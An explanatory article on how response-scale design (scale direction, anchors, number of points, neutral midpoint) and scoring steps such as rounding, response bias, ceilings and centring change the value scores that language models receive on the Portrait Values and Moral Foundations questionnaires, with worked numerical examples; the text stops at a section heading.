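# How the design of the rating scale changes the value scores of language models

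## The questionnaires and how an answer becomes a value score

A value questionnaire is a list of short statements that a respondent rates one at a time, usually by choosing among five or six ordered answers. Researchers average the ratings into a few scores, which they interpret as how much the respondent values kindness, obedience, power and so on. Psychologists designed these questionnaires for people, but since about 2022 researchers have also given them to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to compare the models with one another and with groups of people.

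A rating depends on both the statement and the answers offered. A researcher can list the answers from low to high or from high to low, label them with words, numbers or letters, offer five or six of them, and include or omit a neutral middle answer. These choices can all change the score, even though they are unrelated to how much a respondent values kindness. Research on this topic often uses two questionnaires, the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ), which both exist in several versions.

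### The Portrait Values Questionnaire

The PVQ rests on a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Values, in his definition, are desirable goals that hold across situations and differ in importance. Schwartz (2003), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, derives ten of them from the needs of individuals as organisms, the demands of social interaction and the survival of groups:

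- power: status, and control over people and resources
- achievement: personal success by social standards
- hedonism: pleasure for oneself
- stimulation: excitement and novelty
- self-direction: independent thought and action
- universalism: the welfare of all people and of nature
- benevolence: the welfare of people one is close to
- tradition: respect for the customs of a culture or religion
- conformity: restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms
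- security: safety and stability

The theory arranges the ten values in a circle, where neighbouring values, such as benevolence and universalism, are compatible and opposite values, such as benevolence and power, conflict. The circle is a continuum, so researchers can divide it into more values. The revised questionnaire, the PVQ-RR, has nineteen. It keeps four of the original ten whole and splits the other six; for example, power becomes dominance and resources, and universalism becomes concern, nature and tolerance. It also adds humility and "face", the wish to protect one's public image.

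Each item is a statement describing a person, and the respondent gives one rating of how similar that person is to them. For example, "It is important to her to have a good time" measures hedonism, and "It is important to her never to annoy anyone" measures conformity. Schwartz (2021) explains in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* that people who have never put their values into abstract words can still recognise them when comparing themselves with somebody else. The versions differ mainly in length. The PVQ-21, which the European Social Survey uses, has 21 items, the PVQ-40 has 40, and the PVQ-RR has 57, or three for each of the nineteen values.

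### The Moral Foundations Questionnaire

Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph put forward in 2004, sorts moral intuitions into five foundations: harm (or care), fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority, and purity. The standard questionnaire, the MFQ-30, has six items for each foundation. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues, 2023) reprints it in full with its scoring key.

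The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has two parts. In the relevance part, respondents rate how much a consideration matters when they decide what is right and wrong, for instance "Whether or not someone suffered emotionally" (harm). In the agreement part, they agree or disagree with a statement such as "I am proud of my country's history" (loyalty). Each part has three items for every foundation. Two more items are used only to detect respondents who are not paying attention. In one of these, respondents rate how relevant it is to morality whether someone was good at math.

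Both parts use a scale from 0 to 5, but the numbers have different meanings. For example, a 2 means "slightly relevant" (a weak yes) in the relevance part but "slightly disagree" (a weak no) in the agreement part. The score for a foundation averages answers from both parts as if they were interchangeable.

In 2023 Mohammad Atari and colleagues published a successor, the MFQ-2, partly because critics thought the original fitted Western populations best. It splits fairness into equality ("Our society would have fewer problems if people had the same income") and proportionality ("I think people should be rewarded in proportion to what they contribute"), so it has six foundations, measured with 36 items. It also replaces the two-part format with a single set of five answers. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (Aksoy, 2024) reprints the English version.

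The table lists the answers in order. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the PVQ-RR wording used here.

| PVQ-RR | MFQ-30, relevance | MFQ-30, agreement | MFQ-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Not like me at all | 0 Not at all relevant | 0 Strongly disagree | 1 Does not describe me at all |
| 2 Not like me | 1 Not very relevant | 1 Moderately disagree | 2 Slightly describes me |
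| 3 A little like me | 2 Slightly relevant | 2 Slightly disagree | 3 Moderately describes me |
| 4 Somewhat like me | 3 Somewhat relevant | 3 Slightly agree | 4 Describes me fairly well |
| 5 Like me | 4 Very relevant | 4 Moderately agree | 5 Describes me extremely well |
| 6 Very much like me | 5 Extremely relevant | 5 Strongly agree | |

None of the four columns has a neutral answer. The PVQ answers are also unbalanced, with two for no likeness and four for different degrees of likeness.

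Many personality tests mix forward-keyed items, on which a high rating means more of the trait ("I am talkative"), with reverse-keyed items, on which it means less ("I am quiet"). The PVQ and the MFQ have no reverse-keyed items, and scores on the PVQ, MFQ-30 and MFQ-2 are plain averages of the ratings. Some items contain a negation, such as the one about never annoying anyone, but a high rating still means more conformity. These questionnaires therefore do nothing to offset response bias, a tendency to choose one end, number or position regardless of the item's content. A respondent who favours high numbers scores higher on every PVQ value, whereas on a test with balanced keying, gains on half the items would be offset by losses on the other half.

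### From ratings to a profile

The score for a value is usually the average of its items. Some researchers use the sum instead, which for a six-item MFQ-30 foundation runs from 0 to 30 and is six times the average. Averages are safer when values have different numbers of items, as in the PVQ-21, which has three items for universalism and two for each of the other values. Scores based on more items tend to be more reliable. Reliability is measured here by alpha, an index that rises towards 1 as the items for a value agree more with each other. According to Schwartz's figures, the average alpha of the ten value scores is .57 in the PVQ-21, .64 in the PVQ-40 and .77 in the PVQ-RR.

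PVQ researchers then often centre each value score by subtracting the respondent's average rating over all items. If *m*ᵢ is the average rating on the items for value *i* and *M* is the average over all items, the centred score is *m*ᵢ − *M*.

Schwartz centres the scores because, in his theory, values guide action through their importance relative to one another. Almost any act serves some values and works against others. Going to church, for example, may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence but work against hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. The trade-off between these values predicts whether a person goes, so the absolute rating for tradition is of little use by itself. Schwartz also centres because people use response scales differently, and a respondent who rates everything high should not count as caring more about everything. Centring does not suit every purpose,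 and the scoring manual, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data (instructions for the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire)* (2016), specifies which analyses should use it.

Suppose a questionnaire measures only four values, with two items each, and a respondent answers on the 1–6 scale.

| Value | Ratings | Average | Centred score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 6, 5 | 5.5 | +1.5 |
| Self-direction | 5, 5 | 5.0 | +1.0 |
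| Conformity | 4, 3 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Power | 2, 2 | 2.0 | −2.0 |

The eight ratings add up to 32, so their average is 4.0. Subtracting 4.0 from each value's average gives the last column. If a second respondent rates every item one point lower, the four averages fall to 4.5, 4.0, 2.5 and 1.0, the overall average falls to 3.0, and the centred scores stay the same. Centring removes such a constant shift, but not every distortion that a scale can introduce.

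The full set of scores is the respondent's value profile, which has a level, a spread and an order. The level is the average score, here 4.0 before centring. The spread is the distance between the scores, here 3.5 points from benevolence down to power. The order is the ranking of the values. Centring sets the level to zero but does not change the spread or the order.

Real profiles show why the distinction is useful. Rozen and colleagues compared six language models with PVQ-RR data from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. In the human data, benevolence-caring has the highest centred average of the nineteen values (0.79) and power-dominance has the lowest (−1.40). The researchers prompted OpenAI's GPT-4 to answer as a person who holds a particular value, and varied that value from run to run. Its centred averages were 1.18 for benevolence-caring and −2.14 for power-dominance. The difference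 is in the same direction as in the human data, but it is about 50% larger, at 3.3 points compared with 2.2.

Research on people gives some sense of how large a difference in value scores must be to be taken seriously. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 US adults complete forms of the PVQ-RR before and after a task in which they wrote advice. A conversation of up to ten minutes with a chatbot shifted their priorities from social towards personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points, compared with a control group that read a fixed text. The researchers treat this as a substantive but temporary effect. A change in the response scale that moved a model's scores by half a point would have a larger effect than the chatbot conversation did.

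MFQ studies often skip centring, so their conclusions also depend on the overall level of the scores. For several models, Abdulhai and colleagues added up the absolute differences between the model's raw foundation scores and the averages of human groups. In one sample, DaVinci2, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, was closest to conservatives, with a total distance of 1.230 over the five foundations, compared with 1.483 for moderates and 4.033 for liberals. The distances to conservatives and moderates differ by only about 0.25, and a scale effect that raised every foundation score by 0.2 could change each distance by as much as a full point.

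### Putting an item to a model

A person answers a questionnaire item by ticking a box, whereas a model continues a prompt, a text containing the instructions, the item and usually the permitted answers. The researcher has to write the prompt and then turn the model's continuation into a rating. Both steps vary between studies.

Studies differ in how many items they present at once. Rozen and colleagues put all 57 PVQ-RR items into a single prompt to test whether the answers within one conversation are consistent with one another. Abdulhai and colleagues presented each MFQ item separately and repeated the instructions each time, so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. Rozen and colleagues tried both methods on two of Meta's Llama models. The results differed significantly only in some conditions, and neither method was consistently closer to the human ranking of values.

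The other choice is how to read the answer. The most common way is to let the model write and then look for a rating in the text. Models complicate this when they add explanations, hedge or decline to answer. Aksoy dealt with this by adding rules to the prompt, including a ban on words such as "cannot", "unable" and "unfortunately". *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and Cho, 2024) let the models write freely and used a second model, Claude 3 Haiku, to convert each reply into one of the options. In a manual check of 89 conversions, Claude 3 Haiku was correct on 94.7% of the PVQ-RR items and on all the MFQ-30 items.

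A model's answer to the same item can vary by chance, so researchers usually repeat each item and combine the answers. The rule for combining them affects the score slightly. If a model answers 4 in 26 of 50 runs and 5 in the other 24, a majority vote gives 4 and the mean gives 4.48. Abdulhai and colleagues chose the majority vote, reasoning that no human respondent could give a fractional answer to an item.

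A researcher can also get a rating from the model's probabilities instead of from a written answer. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A researcher with access to these probabilities can take the ones for "1" to "6", rescale them to add up to one, and use either the most likely rating or the average weighted by probability. If 4, 5 and 6 have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the most likely rating is 5 and the weighted average is 0.8 + 2.5 + 1.8 = 5.1. This method gives a finer measurement than a single written answer. It works best when each answer is a single token, such as a digit or a letter. It is harder to use with answers in words, because "Not like me" and "Not like me at all" begin with the same words, so the first token is the same for both.

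### Four features of the response scale

The response scale is the set of available answers, including their wording, numbers and order. For example, two prompts could differ only in their list of answers and share the following text: *Here is a description of a person: "It is important to her to have a good time." How much is this person like you? Reply with one answer from the list.*

| First prompt | Second prompt |
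|---|---|
| 1 = Not like me at all | A = Very much like me |
| 2 = Not like me | B = Like me |
| 3 = A little like me | C = Neither like me nor unlike me |
| 4 = Somewhat like me | D = Not like me |
| 5 = Like me | E = Not like me at all |
| 6 = Very much like me | |

The two prompts differ in four ways. The first is **scale direction**, whether the scale runs from low to high or from high to low. A researcher can reverse the order of the list, the numbering, or both. For example, printing "6 = Very much like me" first reverses the list but keeps the numbering. The second difference is the **anchors**, the words, phrases, numbers or letters attached to the points. The first prompt has numbers and the second has letters, and some of the phrases differ too. The third is the **number of points**, which is six in the first prompt and five in the second. The fourth is that only the second prompt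 has a **neutral midpoint**, an answer that leans toward neither end of the scale. A scale with an odd number of points does not always have one. The third of the five MFQ-2 answers is "Moderately describes me", and a respondent who chooses it has accepted the description to a fair degree.

Published studies differ on all of these except the last, even when they use the same questionnaire. The European Social Survey numbers its PVQ answers the opposite way from the PVQ-RR, so that 6 means "Not like me at all", and it accepts "Don't know" as a reply outside the scale. GESIS, a German social-science institute that documents survey instruments, advises users to invert every rating before scoring, so that high scores mean high importance. If a researcher forgets this step, the published profile will rank the values in reverse order. The inversion applies to the whole scale and is unrelated to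 reverse-keyed items.

Rozen and colleagues told the language models in their prompt that the scale ran from 1 to 6 and labelled only the two ends, although Schwartz's questionnaire labels every point. Lee and colleagues also used the PVQ-RR, but offered six worded answers lettered A to F, which they scored from 0 to 5. Their fourth answer was "Moderately like you", while the version that Rozen and colleagues reproduce has "Somewhat like me". The table of sample items in Lee and colleagues' paper gives a third wording, with "Not really like me" as the second answer. In the MFQ studies, Abdulhai and colleagues and Aksoy showed the models phrases without numbers and attached the numbers afterwards. Scoring from 0 to 5 instead of 1 to 6 lowers every rating by one, which makes no difference once the scores are centred. But arithmetic cannot show whether a model that picks "E" from a list of phrases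 would also have written "5" on a scale with only its ends labelled.

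## How a scale change enters a value score

Suppose a researcher gives a model the same PVQ items twice, first with six answer options and then with five, and its benevolence score rises. This can happen without any change in the model. The five-point scale may have rounded the answers differently, its wording may have pushed all the ratings towards one end, or some ratings may have reached the top of the scale. These effects look the same in a single score, but they differ in how large they can get, whether centring removes them, and how they affect the rest of the profile.

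### Rounding

Ratings from different scales need a common unit before anyone can compare them. The normalised score places every rating between 0 and 1:

*z* = (*r* − *L*) / (*H* − *L*)

The rescaled rating is *z* = (*r* − *L*)/(*H* − *L*), where *r* is the rating, *L* the lowest number on the scale and *H* the highest. A rating of 4 becomes 0.6 on a 1–6 scale, 0.75 on a 1–5 scale and 0.8 on a 0–5 scale. If the highest number means the least agreement, 1 − *z* replaces *z*.

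Dividing a difference between two scores by the range, *H* − *L*, is enough to make it comparable across scales. In GPT-4's profile, the gap of 3.3 points between benevolence-caring and power-dominance is 0.66 of the range of a 1–6 scale. On a 1–5 scale, the same fraction would be only 2.6 points. Researchers therefore need to divide centred scores from five-point and six-point questionnaires by their respective ranges before comparing them.

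The formula spaces neighbouring answers equally, which their wording may not support. On the PVQ, "A little like me" has a normalised score of 0.4, below the numerical middle, although it expresses some likeness. Schwartz deliberately put more answers on the "like me" side because people in pretests used that side more often, and the extra answers let them make finer distinctions. A normalised score gives an answer's position in the list, so 0.5 means neutrality only on a symmetrical scale.

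Suppose a respondent has a fixed position between 0 and 1 on each item and always picks the nearest answer. The answers have normalised scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on a five-point scale, and 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 on a six-point scale, so the same position can produce quite different scores.

| Fixed position | Score on five points | Score on six points | Change from five to six |
|---|---|---|---|
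| 0.12 | 0 | 0.20 | +0.20 |
| 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.40 | +0.15 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| 0.88 | 1 | 0.80 | −0.20 |

The size of the error depends on the distance between adjacent answers, which is 1/(*n* − 1) on a scale with *n* points. A position is never more than half that distance from the nearest answer, so the error is at most 1/(2(*n* − 1)). If positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, errors are spread evenly between zero and this maximum, and the average error is 1/(4(*n* − 1)). The average is 0.0625 for five points, 0.05 for six and 0.042 for seven.

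These errors are small, but a comparison of two scales includes both. With evenly spread positions, the five-point and six-point scores for one item differ by 0.075 on average, or 0.375 points on a 1–6 scale. Rahman and colleagues found a shift of similar size, 0.31 to 0.43 points, after a conversation with a chatbot, although they compared averages over many items and people. The largest possible difference is 0.2, for positions just above 0.1 or just below 0.9. If a normalised score changes by more than 0.2 between the five-point and six-point scales, rounding to the nearest answer cannot be the only cause.

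Averaging several items may not remove rounding errors, although it tends to remove random ones. *Scale Coarseness as a Methodological Artifact* (Aguinis, Pierce and Culpepper, 2009) explains why. A respondent whose true position is 4.4 on a 1–5 scale has to answer 4 on every item, so the average is also too low by 0.4. Another respondent, at 3.7, also answers 4 every time, and the two become indistinguishable. Alpha is a poor warning sign of this problem, because in most of the experiments the paper reviews, reliability hardly depended on the number of scale points.

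Their example assumes the same position on every item. The items for a value usually differ, and then some errors are upward and others downward. The errors may still be large enough to reverse two values, as in this invented case with two items each:

| Value | Positions on its two items | True average | Average on five points | Average on six points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.20 |
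| Tradition | 0.02, 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.125 | 0.10 |

The underlying position is slightly higher for security than for tradition. A six-point scale preserves that order, but a five-point scale reverses it. On a single item, rounding can produce a tie but can't reverse the order, because a higher position never gets a lower rating. The order can reverse once a researcher averages several items.

Random variation between runs can reduce the error. In the earlier five-point example, if the position of 0.12 varies evenly between −0.005 and 0.245 from run to run, it lies above 0.125, the border between the first two answers, in 48% of runs. Those runs score 0.25 and the others score 0, so the average over many runs is 0.48 × 0.25 = 0.12, which is the true position. If a model gives its most probable answer every time, repeating the item does not reduce the error. Averaging the ratings, weighted by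 their probabilities, may recover some of the lost detail, but only if those probabilities depend on how close the model's position is to each answer.

### Response bias

Rounding can move a rating either way, depending on where the position lies. A response bias pushes ratings in one direction whatever the item is about. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, express the difference between a trait and a bias in one equation:

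*x* = *m* + *k*(*θ* − *m*) + *b* + *ε*

- *x* is the rating that a respondent gives to an item.
- *m* is the numerical middle of the scale, for example 3.5 on a 1–6 scale.
- *k* is the keying of the item: +1 if it is forward-keyed and −1 if it is reverse-keyed.
- *θ* (theta) is the respondent's trait, in the units of the scale.
- *b* is the respondent's bias, positive if it raises ratings and negative if it lowers them.
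- *ε* (epsilon) is random error, which differs from one answer to the next.

On a forward-keyed item, *k* is +1, the two *m*s cancel, and the expected rating is *θ* + *b*. On a reverse-keyed item, *k* is −1 and the expected rating is 2*m* − *θ* + *b*. Reverse keying changes the sign of the trait *θ* but not of the bias *b*.

With forward-keyed items alone, the data contain only the sum *θ* + *b*. Raising the trait by one point and lowering the bias by one point leaves every expected rating as it was. Adding more items reduces the random error but still yields only the sum. Two invented respondents on a 1–6 scale show the problem:

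| Respondent | Trait *θ* | Bias *b* | Forward-keyed item | Reverse-keyed item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| B | 4 | +1 | 5 | 4 |

The respondents give the same answer to the forward-keyed item but different answers to the reverse-keyed item. If *F* is a respondent's average on forward-keyed items and *R* is the average on reverse-keyed items, then the trait is *θ* = *m* + (*F* − *R*)/2 and the bias is *b* = (*F* + *R*)/2 − *m*. For respondent B, *θ* = 3.5 + 0.5 = 4 and *b* = 4.5 − 3.5 = 1.

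The equation also gives a way to test whether a group of respondents differs mainly in the trait or in bias. *F* and *R* should be negatively correlated if the differences come mainly from the trait, and positively correlated if they come mainly from bias. Assuming that trait and bias are independent, the covariance of *F* and *R* is the variance of *b* minus the variance of *θ*. When there are enough items for random error to be negligible, the share of the systematic differences that comes from bias is (1 + *ρ*)/2, where *ρ* (rho) is the correlation. A correlation of −1 means that none of these differences come from bias, 0 means that half do, and +1 means that all do.

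Meyer and colleagues applied this test to 56 language models. Forty-six had open weights and 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the other ten were proprietary, including versions of GPT-5.4, Claude, Gemini and Grok available in spring 2026. The models answered 29 instruments: the five scales of a 300-item personality test and 24 measures of willingness to take risks, some of which were questionnaires and others choices between gambles. The researchers presented each item in a new conversation. For comparison, they had data from 20,993 people on the personality test and 1,507 on the risk measures.

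The personality test has nearly equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" for neuroticism. Across the five traits, the correlation between the two kinds of item ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in the models. By the formula above, bias accounts for 9–16% of the systematic differences between people and 81–90% of those between models.

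Five models gave the same number to every item, so their answers reflected only bias, but the correlations stayed positive without them, at +0.55 to +0.74. Negations in the reverse-keyed items didn't explain the correlations either, since leaving those items out changed them by less than 0.1. Larger open models were slightly less biased than smaller ones, but the relation was weak and not statistically significant for any trait. Proprietary models averaged 0.23 on the study's index of absolute bias, compared with 0.48 for the open models and 0.09 for the average human profile.

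Across the 29 instruments, models' answers looked less consistent as the share of reverse-keyed items rose, with a correlation of −0.95 (−0.41 in people). On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, alpha, the measure of consistency, was between 0.85 and 0.96, which researchers would normally take as a sign of a well-measured trait. On balanced instruments, it fell to about zero. The pattern persisted when the researchers reversed the order of the answers for all items. The PVQ and the MFQ have no reverse-keyed items, so a model's high alpha on either may mean only that the same bias affects all the items.

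This last step is an inference, because Meyer and colleagues tested no value questionnaire and mainly compared items, not response scales. They did not measure how much *b* changes when the same items come with new anchors or fewer points. In their equation, however, a change in *b* shifts the expected ratings even if *θ* stays the same. If one scale gives a model a bias of 0.2 and another gives it 0.7, every expected forward-keyed rating is half a point higher on the second scale.

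The figure of 81–90% also describes differences between models on one trait at a time. It does not mean that 81–90% of a model's score is bias, or that bias mostly determines how values rank within one model. The figure is a ratio, so it can be high because the models' biases differ greatly or because their traits differ little, and models with similar training could plausibly have similar traits. Both reasons seem to apply here, since the models' trait estimates were close together near the middle of the scale while their bias estimates were widely scattered.

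The bias can favour either agreement or disagreement. In people, the familiar form is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, but in Meyer and colleagues' study some models leaned towards high ratings and others towards low ones. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found no general tendency to agree in tasks that ask models to classify legal texts. He gave five models the same questions as a choice between two named options and as a yes/no question. In English, the yes/no format increased the choice of the second option, now worded "no", by 31% to 203%. When he asked whether the model disagreed, "no" stood for the first option, and all five models chose that option less often than when it was named. Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no" whatever it means. A tendency to reject the suggested answer fits his counts at least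 as well, because the models moved towards the second option with both yes/no questions.

Braun's tasks had only two answers and did not concern values, so his percentages do not apply to the PVQ. In principle, a model could be biased toward a particular word, number or place in the list, as well as toward agreeing or disagreeing. The kind of bias matters when a researcher changes the scale. For example, a preference for large numbers raises scores if 6 means "Very much like me" and lowers them if 6 means "Not like me at all", so researchers average over the two scale directions.

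### Floors and ceilings

The equation for *x* has no upper or lower limit, but a response scale does. Suppose a new scale raises all ratings by 0.5. A value that scored 2.5 moves to 3.0, but one that scored 5.8 can only reach 6.0, the top of the scale. The gap between them shrinks from 3.3 to 3.0, and centring does not restore it. The centred scores change from −1.65 and +1.65 to −1.5 and +1.5.

In the earlier example of a respondent with four values, lowering all eight ratings by one point changed no centred score. Raising them by one point does change the centred scores, because one of the two benevolence ratings is already 6 and cannot go higher.

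| Value | Ratings after the push | Average before | Average after | Centred before | Centred after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 6, 6 | 5.5 | 6.0 | +1.5 | +1.125 |
| Self-direction | 6, 6 | 5.0 | 6.0 | +1.0 | +1.125 |
| Conformity | 5, 4 | 3.5 | 4.5 | −0.5 | −0.375 |
| Power | 3, 3 | 2.0 | 3.0 | −2.0 | −1.875 |

Benevolence and self-direction are now tied, and the gap between the highest and lowest values has fallen from 3.5 points to 3.0. The centred scores of the other three values have risen by 0.125, even though the push had its full effect on them. This is because the blocked rating lowers the overall average, which centring subtracts from every score.

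With three items per value, as in the PVQ-RR, a ceiling can even reverse the order of two values. Ratings of 6, 6 and 3 average 5.0, and ratings of 5, 5 and 4 average 4.67. If every rating rises by one point, up to the maximum of 6, they become 6, 6 and 4 (average 5.33) and 6, 6 and 5 (average 5.67). The first value gains only a third of a point because two of its ratings were already at the maximum, while the second gains a full point.

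A ceiling distorts a value profile more when the ratings start close to it. A model that rates most values 5 or 6 has little room above, so a scale that shifts its ratings upward compresses the profile, while one that shifts them downward by the same amount may spread it out again. Averaging the results from two such scales therefore does not give the profile the model would have without any shift.

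Because ratings are rounded to whole numbers, a small, uniform push changes some ratings and not others. On a 1–6 scale, a push of 0.2 moves a position of 4.4 to 4.6, which changes the rating from 4 to 5, but it moves a position of 4.0 to 4.2, which leaves the rating at 4. Across many items with varied positions, about a fifth of the ratings rise by a full point, so the average rises by about 0.2. But a PVQ-RR value has only three items, so its score can rise only by 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. Values that received the same push can therefore show different shifts, and subtracting the overall average will not remove these differences.

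### What centring removes

Centring removes response bias if the bias is the same for all items and no rating reaches an end of the scale. All PVQ items are forward-keyed, so in the response-bias equation the expected average for value *i* is *θ*ᵢ + *b*, and the expected average over all items is the mean trait plus *b*. Subtracting the second from the first cancels *b* and leaves *θ*ᵢ minus the mean trait. Under these conditions, a questionnaire without reverse-keyed items can still measure how important values are relative to one another.

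The assumption of equal bias is plausible within one questionnaire. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was most stable between scales of the same inventory and less stable between questionnaires and behavioural tasks. Centring would also remove the bias from the MFQ-30, even if its relevance and agreement parts, which use different answers, produced different biases. Each foundation has three items from each part, so the two biases add the same amount to every foundation. But if the bias depends on the item, centring removes only its average. For example, if a model leans towards "Like me" only when a description is flattering, the bias raises its benevolence score more than its power score, and that difference remains after centring.

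Centring also removes the mean trait, and psychologists disagree about whether that is a loss. Rahman and colleagues follow Schwartz in treating a respondent who rates every item 5 and one who rates every item 3 as having the same priorities. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, object that the first respondent may be guided more by values in general. In data from 54,673 European adults, people with higher average ratings were more likely to report a sense of direction in life (a correlation of 0.22). Centring reduced that item's correlation with self-direction from 0.23 to 0.11.

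How much information centring removes depends on the respondents. In six samples of people, the average rating was almost the same as the first principal component, the dimension that captures the most variation in the ratings, and this component accounted for 27–46% of the variation. If models differ in bias as much on value questionnaires as they do on personality tests, their average ratings would contain less real information than people's do, and the argument for centring would be stronger for models. This can't be settled yet because no available study has given models a value questionnaire with balanced keying.

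Simulations do not give a general rule for when to centre scores either. Rudnev (2021), in *Caveats of non-ipsatization of basic values*, generated artificial value data and compared centred with uncentred scores. (Centring is a form of ipsatization, which means correcting a respondent's scores by their common component.) When the data contained such a component, centring gave more accurate scores unless the values themselves were consistently and positively correlated. Rudnev concludes that either choice can cause bias, depending on the data. With only forward-keyed items, a researcher who finds that all the values of a group of models rise and fall together cannot tell a shared bias from values that really are correlated.

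Because centred ratings average zero, one value's centred score cannot rise unless another's falls. Suppose a questionnaire has the same number of items for each of four values, and a new scale raises the average benevolence rating by one point but leaves the other ratings unchanged. The overall average rises by 0.25, so after centring, benevolence gains 0.75 and each of the other three values loses 0.25. A researcher who saw only the centred scores might report that the scale affects all four values. For this reason, Rahman and colleagues also published uncentred averages and the change in the overall average.

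Finally, centring cannot correct a difference in how widely respondents spread their ratings. One respondent may answer with 1s and 6s where another with the same values uses 3s and 4s. In a chapter for the European Social Survey (2023), Schwartz describes an alternative to centring: statistically holding each person's average rating constant when relating values to something else. Neither method changes the distances between a person's own ratings, which he treats as a real sign of how sharply the person distinguishes between values. He advises against also dividing by the person's standard deviation, which would give everyone the same spread, because this multiplies the effect of errors in single answers. If someone rated all values nearly the same, for instance, their scores would become as varied as anyone else's, and much of that variation would be random error.

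The assumption that these distances are real is questionable for a language model. In Rozen and colleagues' study, GPT-4's profile was more spread out than the human one. This would happen if GPT-4 had stronger priorities, but also if it tended to use the ends of the scale, which were the only points labelled in the prompt. We cannot distinguish between these explanations using the centred scores.

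### Level, spread and order

The division of a profile into level, spread and order adapts an older one. Budescu traces the older division to Raymond Cattell, who in 1949 proposed level, scatter and shape and allowed that these components might depend on one another. In *Quantification of Profiles*, Davenport and Davison (2012) define the level as the average of the scores and the pattern as the deviations from that average, so the pattern combines scatter and shape. Centred scores are this pattern. Order is coarser than shape because it records only which value is higher, not by how much.

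The table applies the three aspects to the effects described above. It includes a uniform stretch, which moves every rating away from the middle of the scale in proportion to its distance from the middle.

| Effect | Level | Spread | Order | Does centring remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding | Changes little if positions are varied, more if they cluster | Can grow or shrink | Can produce ties, and reversals between averages | No |
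| Equal push on all ratings, none near an end | Moves by the full push | Unchanged | Unchanged | Yes |
| Push that differs between values | Moves by the average push | Can grow or shrink | Can change | Only the average push |
| Push into a floor or ceiling | Moves by less than the push | Usually shrinks | Can produce ties, and reversals between averages | No |
| Uniform stretch | Moves away from the middle, unless it is already there | Grows | Unchanged | No |

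Which of these effects matters depends on what a study concludes from the profile. All three aspects affect the raw-score distances that Abdulhai and colleagues used. Level and uniform stretching don't affect a correlation between a model's profile and a human one, but rounding and ceilings can. A ranking is less sensitive still, and is most likely to change among values with nearly equal scores. In the four-value example, one blocked rating tied benevolence with self-direction, which had been half a point apart, whereas power, 1.5 points below the next value, stayed last.

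## Scale direction

Reversing a response scale keeps the wording and number of answers the same, so neither can explain a change in the scores. A respondent who chooses answers by their meaning should get the same value profile in both directions, once the researcher recodes the ratings so that high scores mean high importance. Language models' profiles often change anyway. How to interpret the change depends on what the researcher reversed.

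### Reversing the list, the numbers or both

Each answer on a numbered scale has a phrase, a number and a place in the list. The table shows how the first and last lines of the PVQ-RR scale change when a researcher reverses the list, the numbers or both.

| | 6 means "Very much like me" | 1 means "Very much like me" |
|---|---|---|
| "Very much like me" is last | Original scale: "1 Not like me at all" to "6 Very much like me" | Numbers reversed: "6 Not like me at all" to "1 Very much like me" |
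| "Very much like me" is first | List reversed: "6 Very much like me" to "1 Not like me at all" | Both reversed: "1 Very much like me" to "6 Not like me at all" |

Reversing both the order of the labels and the number attached to each has the practical advantage that the numbers still increase down the page. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to judge fictional job applicants, tenants, immigrants and salaries. To reverse the scale, they kept the numbers in place and reversed the labels, then inverted the ratings.

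If a model's scores differ between the original scale and one with both the numbering and the list order reversed, the model may favour certain numbers or certain places in the list. Comparing all four prompts can separate these explanations, but comparing only these two cannot. Let *n* be the pull towards high numbers, *p* the pull towards the end of the list, and *θ* the score without either. The last column shows an invented model with *θ* = 4, *n* = 0.3 and *p* = −0.1. The negative *p* means that the model slightly favours the start of the list.

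| Scale | Expected score after recoding | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Original | *θ* + *n* + *p* | 4.2 |
| List reversed | *θ* + *n* − *p* | 4.4 |
| Numbers reversed | *θ* − *n* + *p* | 3.6 |
| Both reversed | *θ* − *n* − *p* | 3.8 |

The average of all four scores is *θ*. The two scales on which 6 means "Very much like me" average 4.3 and the other two average 3.7, so *n*, half the difference, is 0.3. The scales with "Very much like me" last average 3.9 and those with it first average 4.1, so *p*, also half the difference, is −0.1. Because there are four scores and three unknowns, we can also check the assumption that the pulls simply add up. If they do, the original score plus the score with both the numbering and the order reversed should equal the sum of the other two. Here both sums are 8.0.

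A researcher who compared only the original scale and the one with both reversed would find a difference of 0.4 and a combined pull of 0.2. If *n* and *p* were equal and opposite, these two scales would give the same score. The model would then seem insensitive to direction, even though reversing only the list would change its score.

A model can favor certain letters just as it can favor certain numbers. If the prompt offers only phrases, without letters or numbers, the researcher can reverse only their order, so the comparison measures only *p*.

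These reversals do not remove a preference for agreement. A model that tends to accept any description will choose "Very much like me" regardless of the phrase's position or number. This preference raises all four scores equally, so it remains in the average. Only reverse-keyed items can expose it, which may be why Meyer and colleagues still found strong response bias after reversing the answers.

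### A test on the Norwegian MFQ-30

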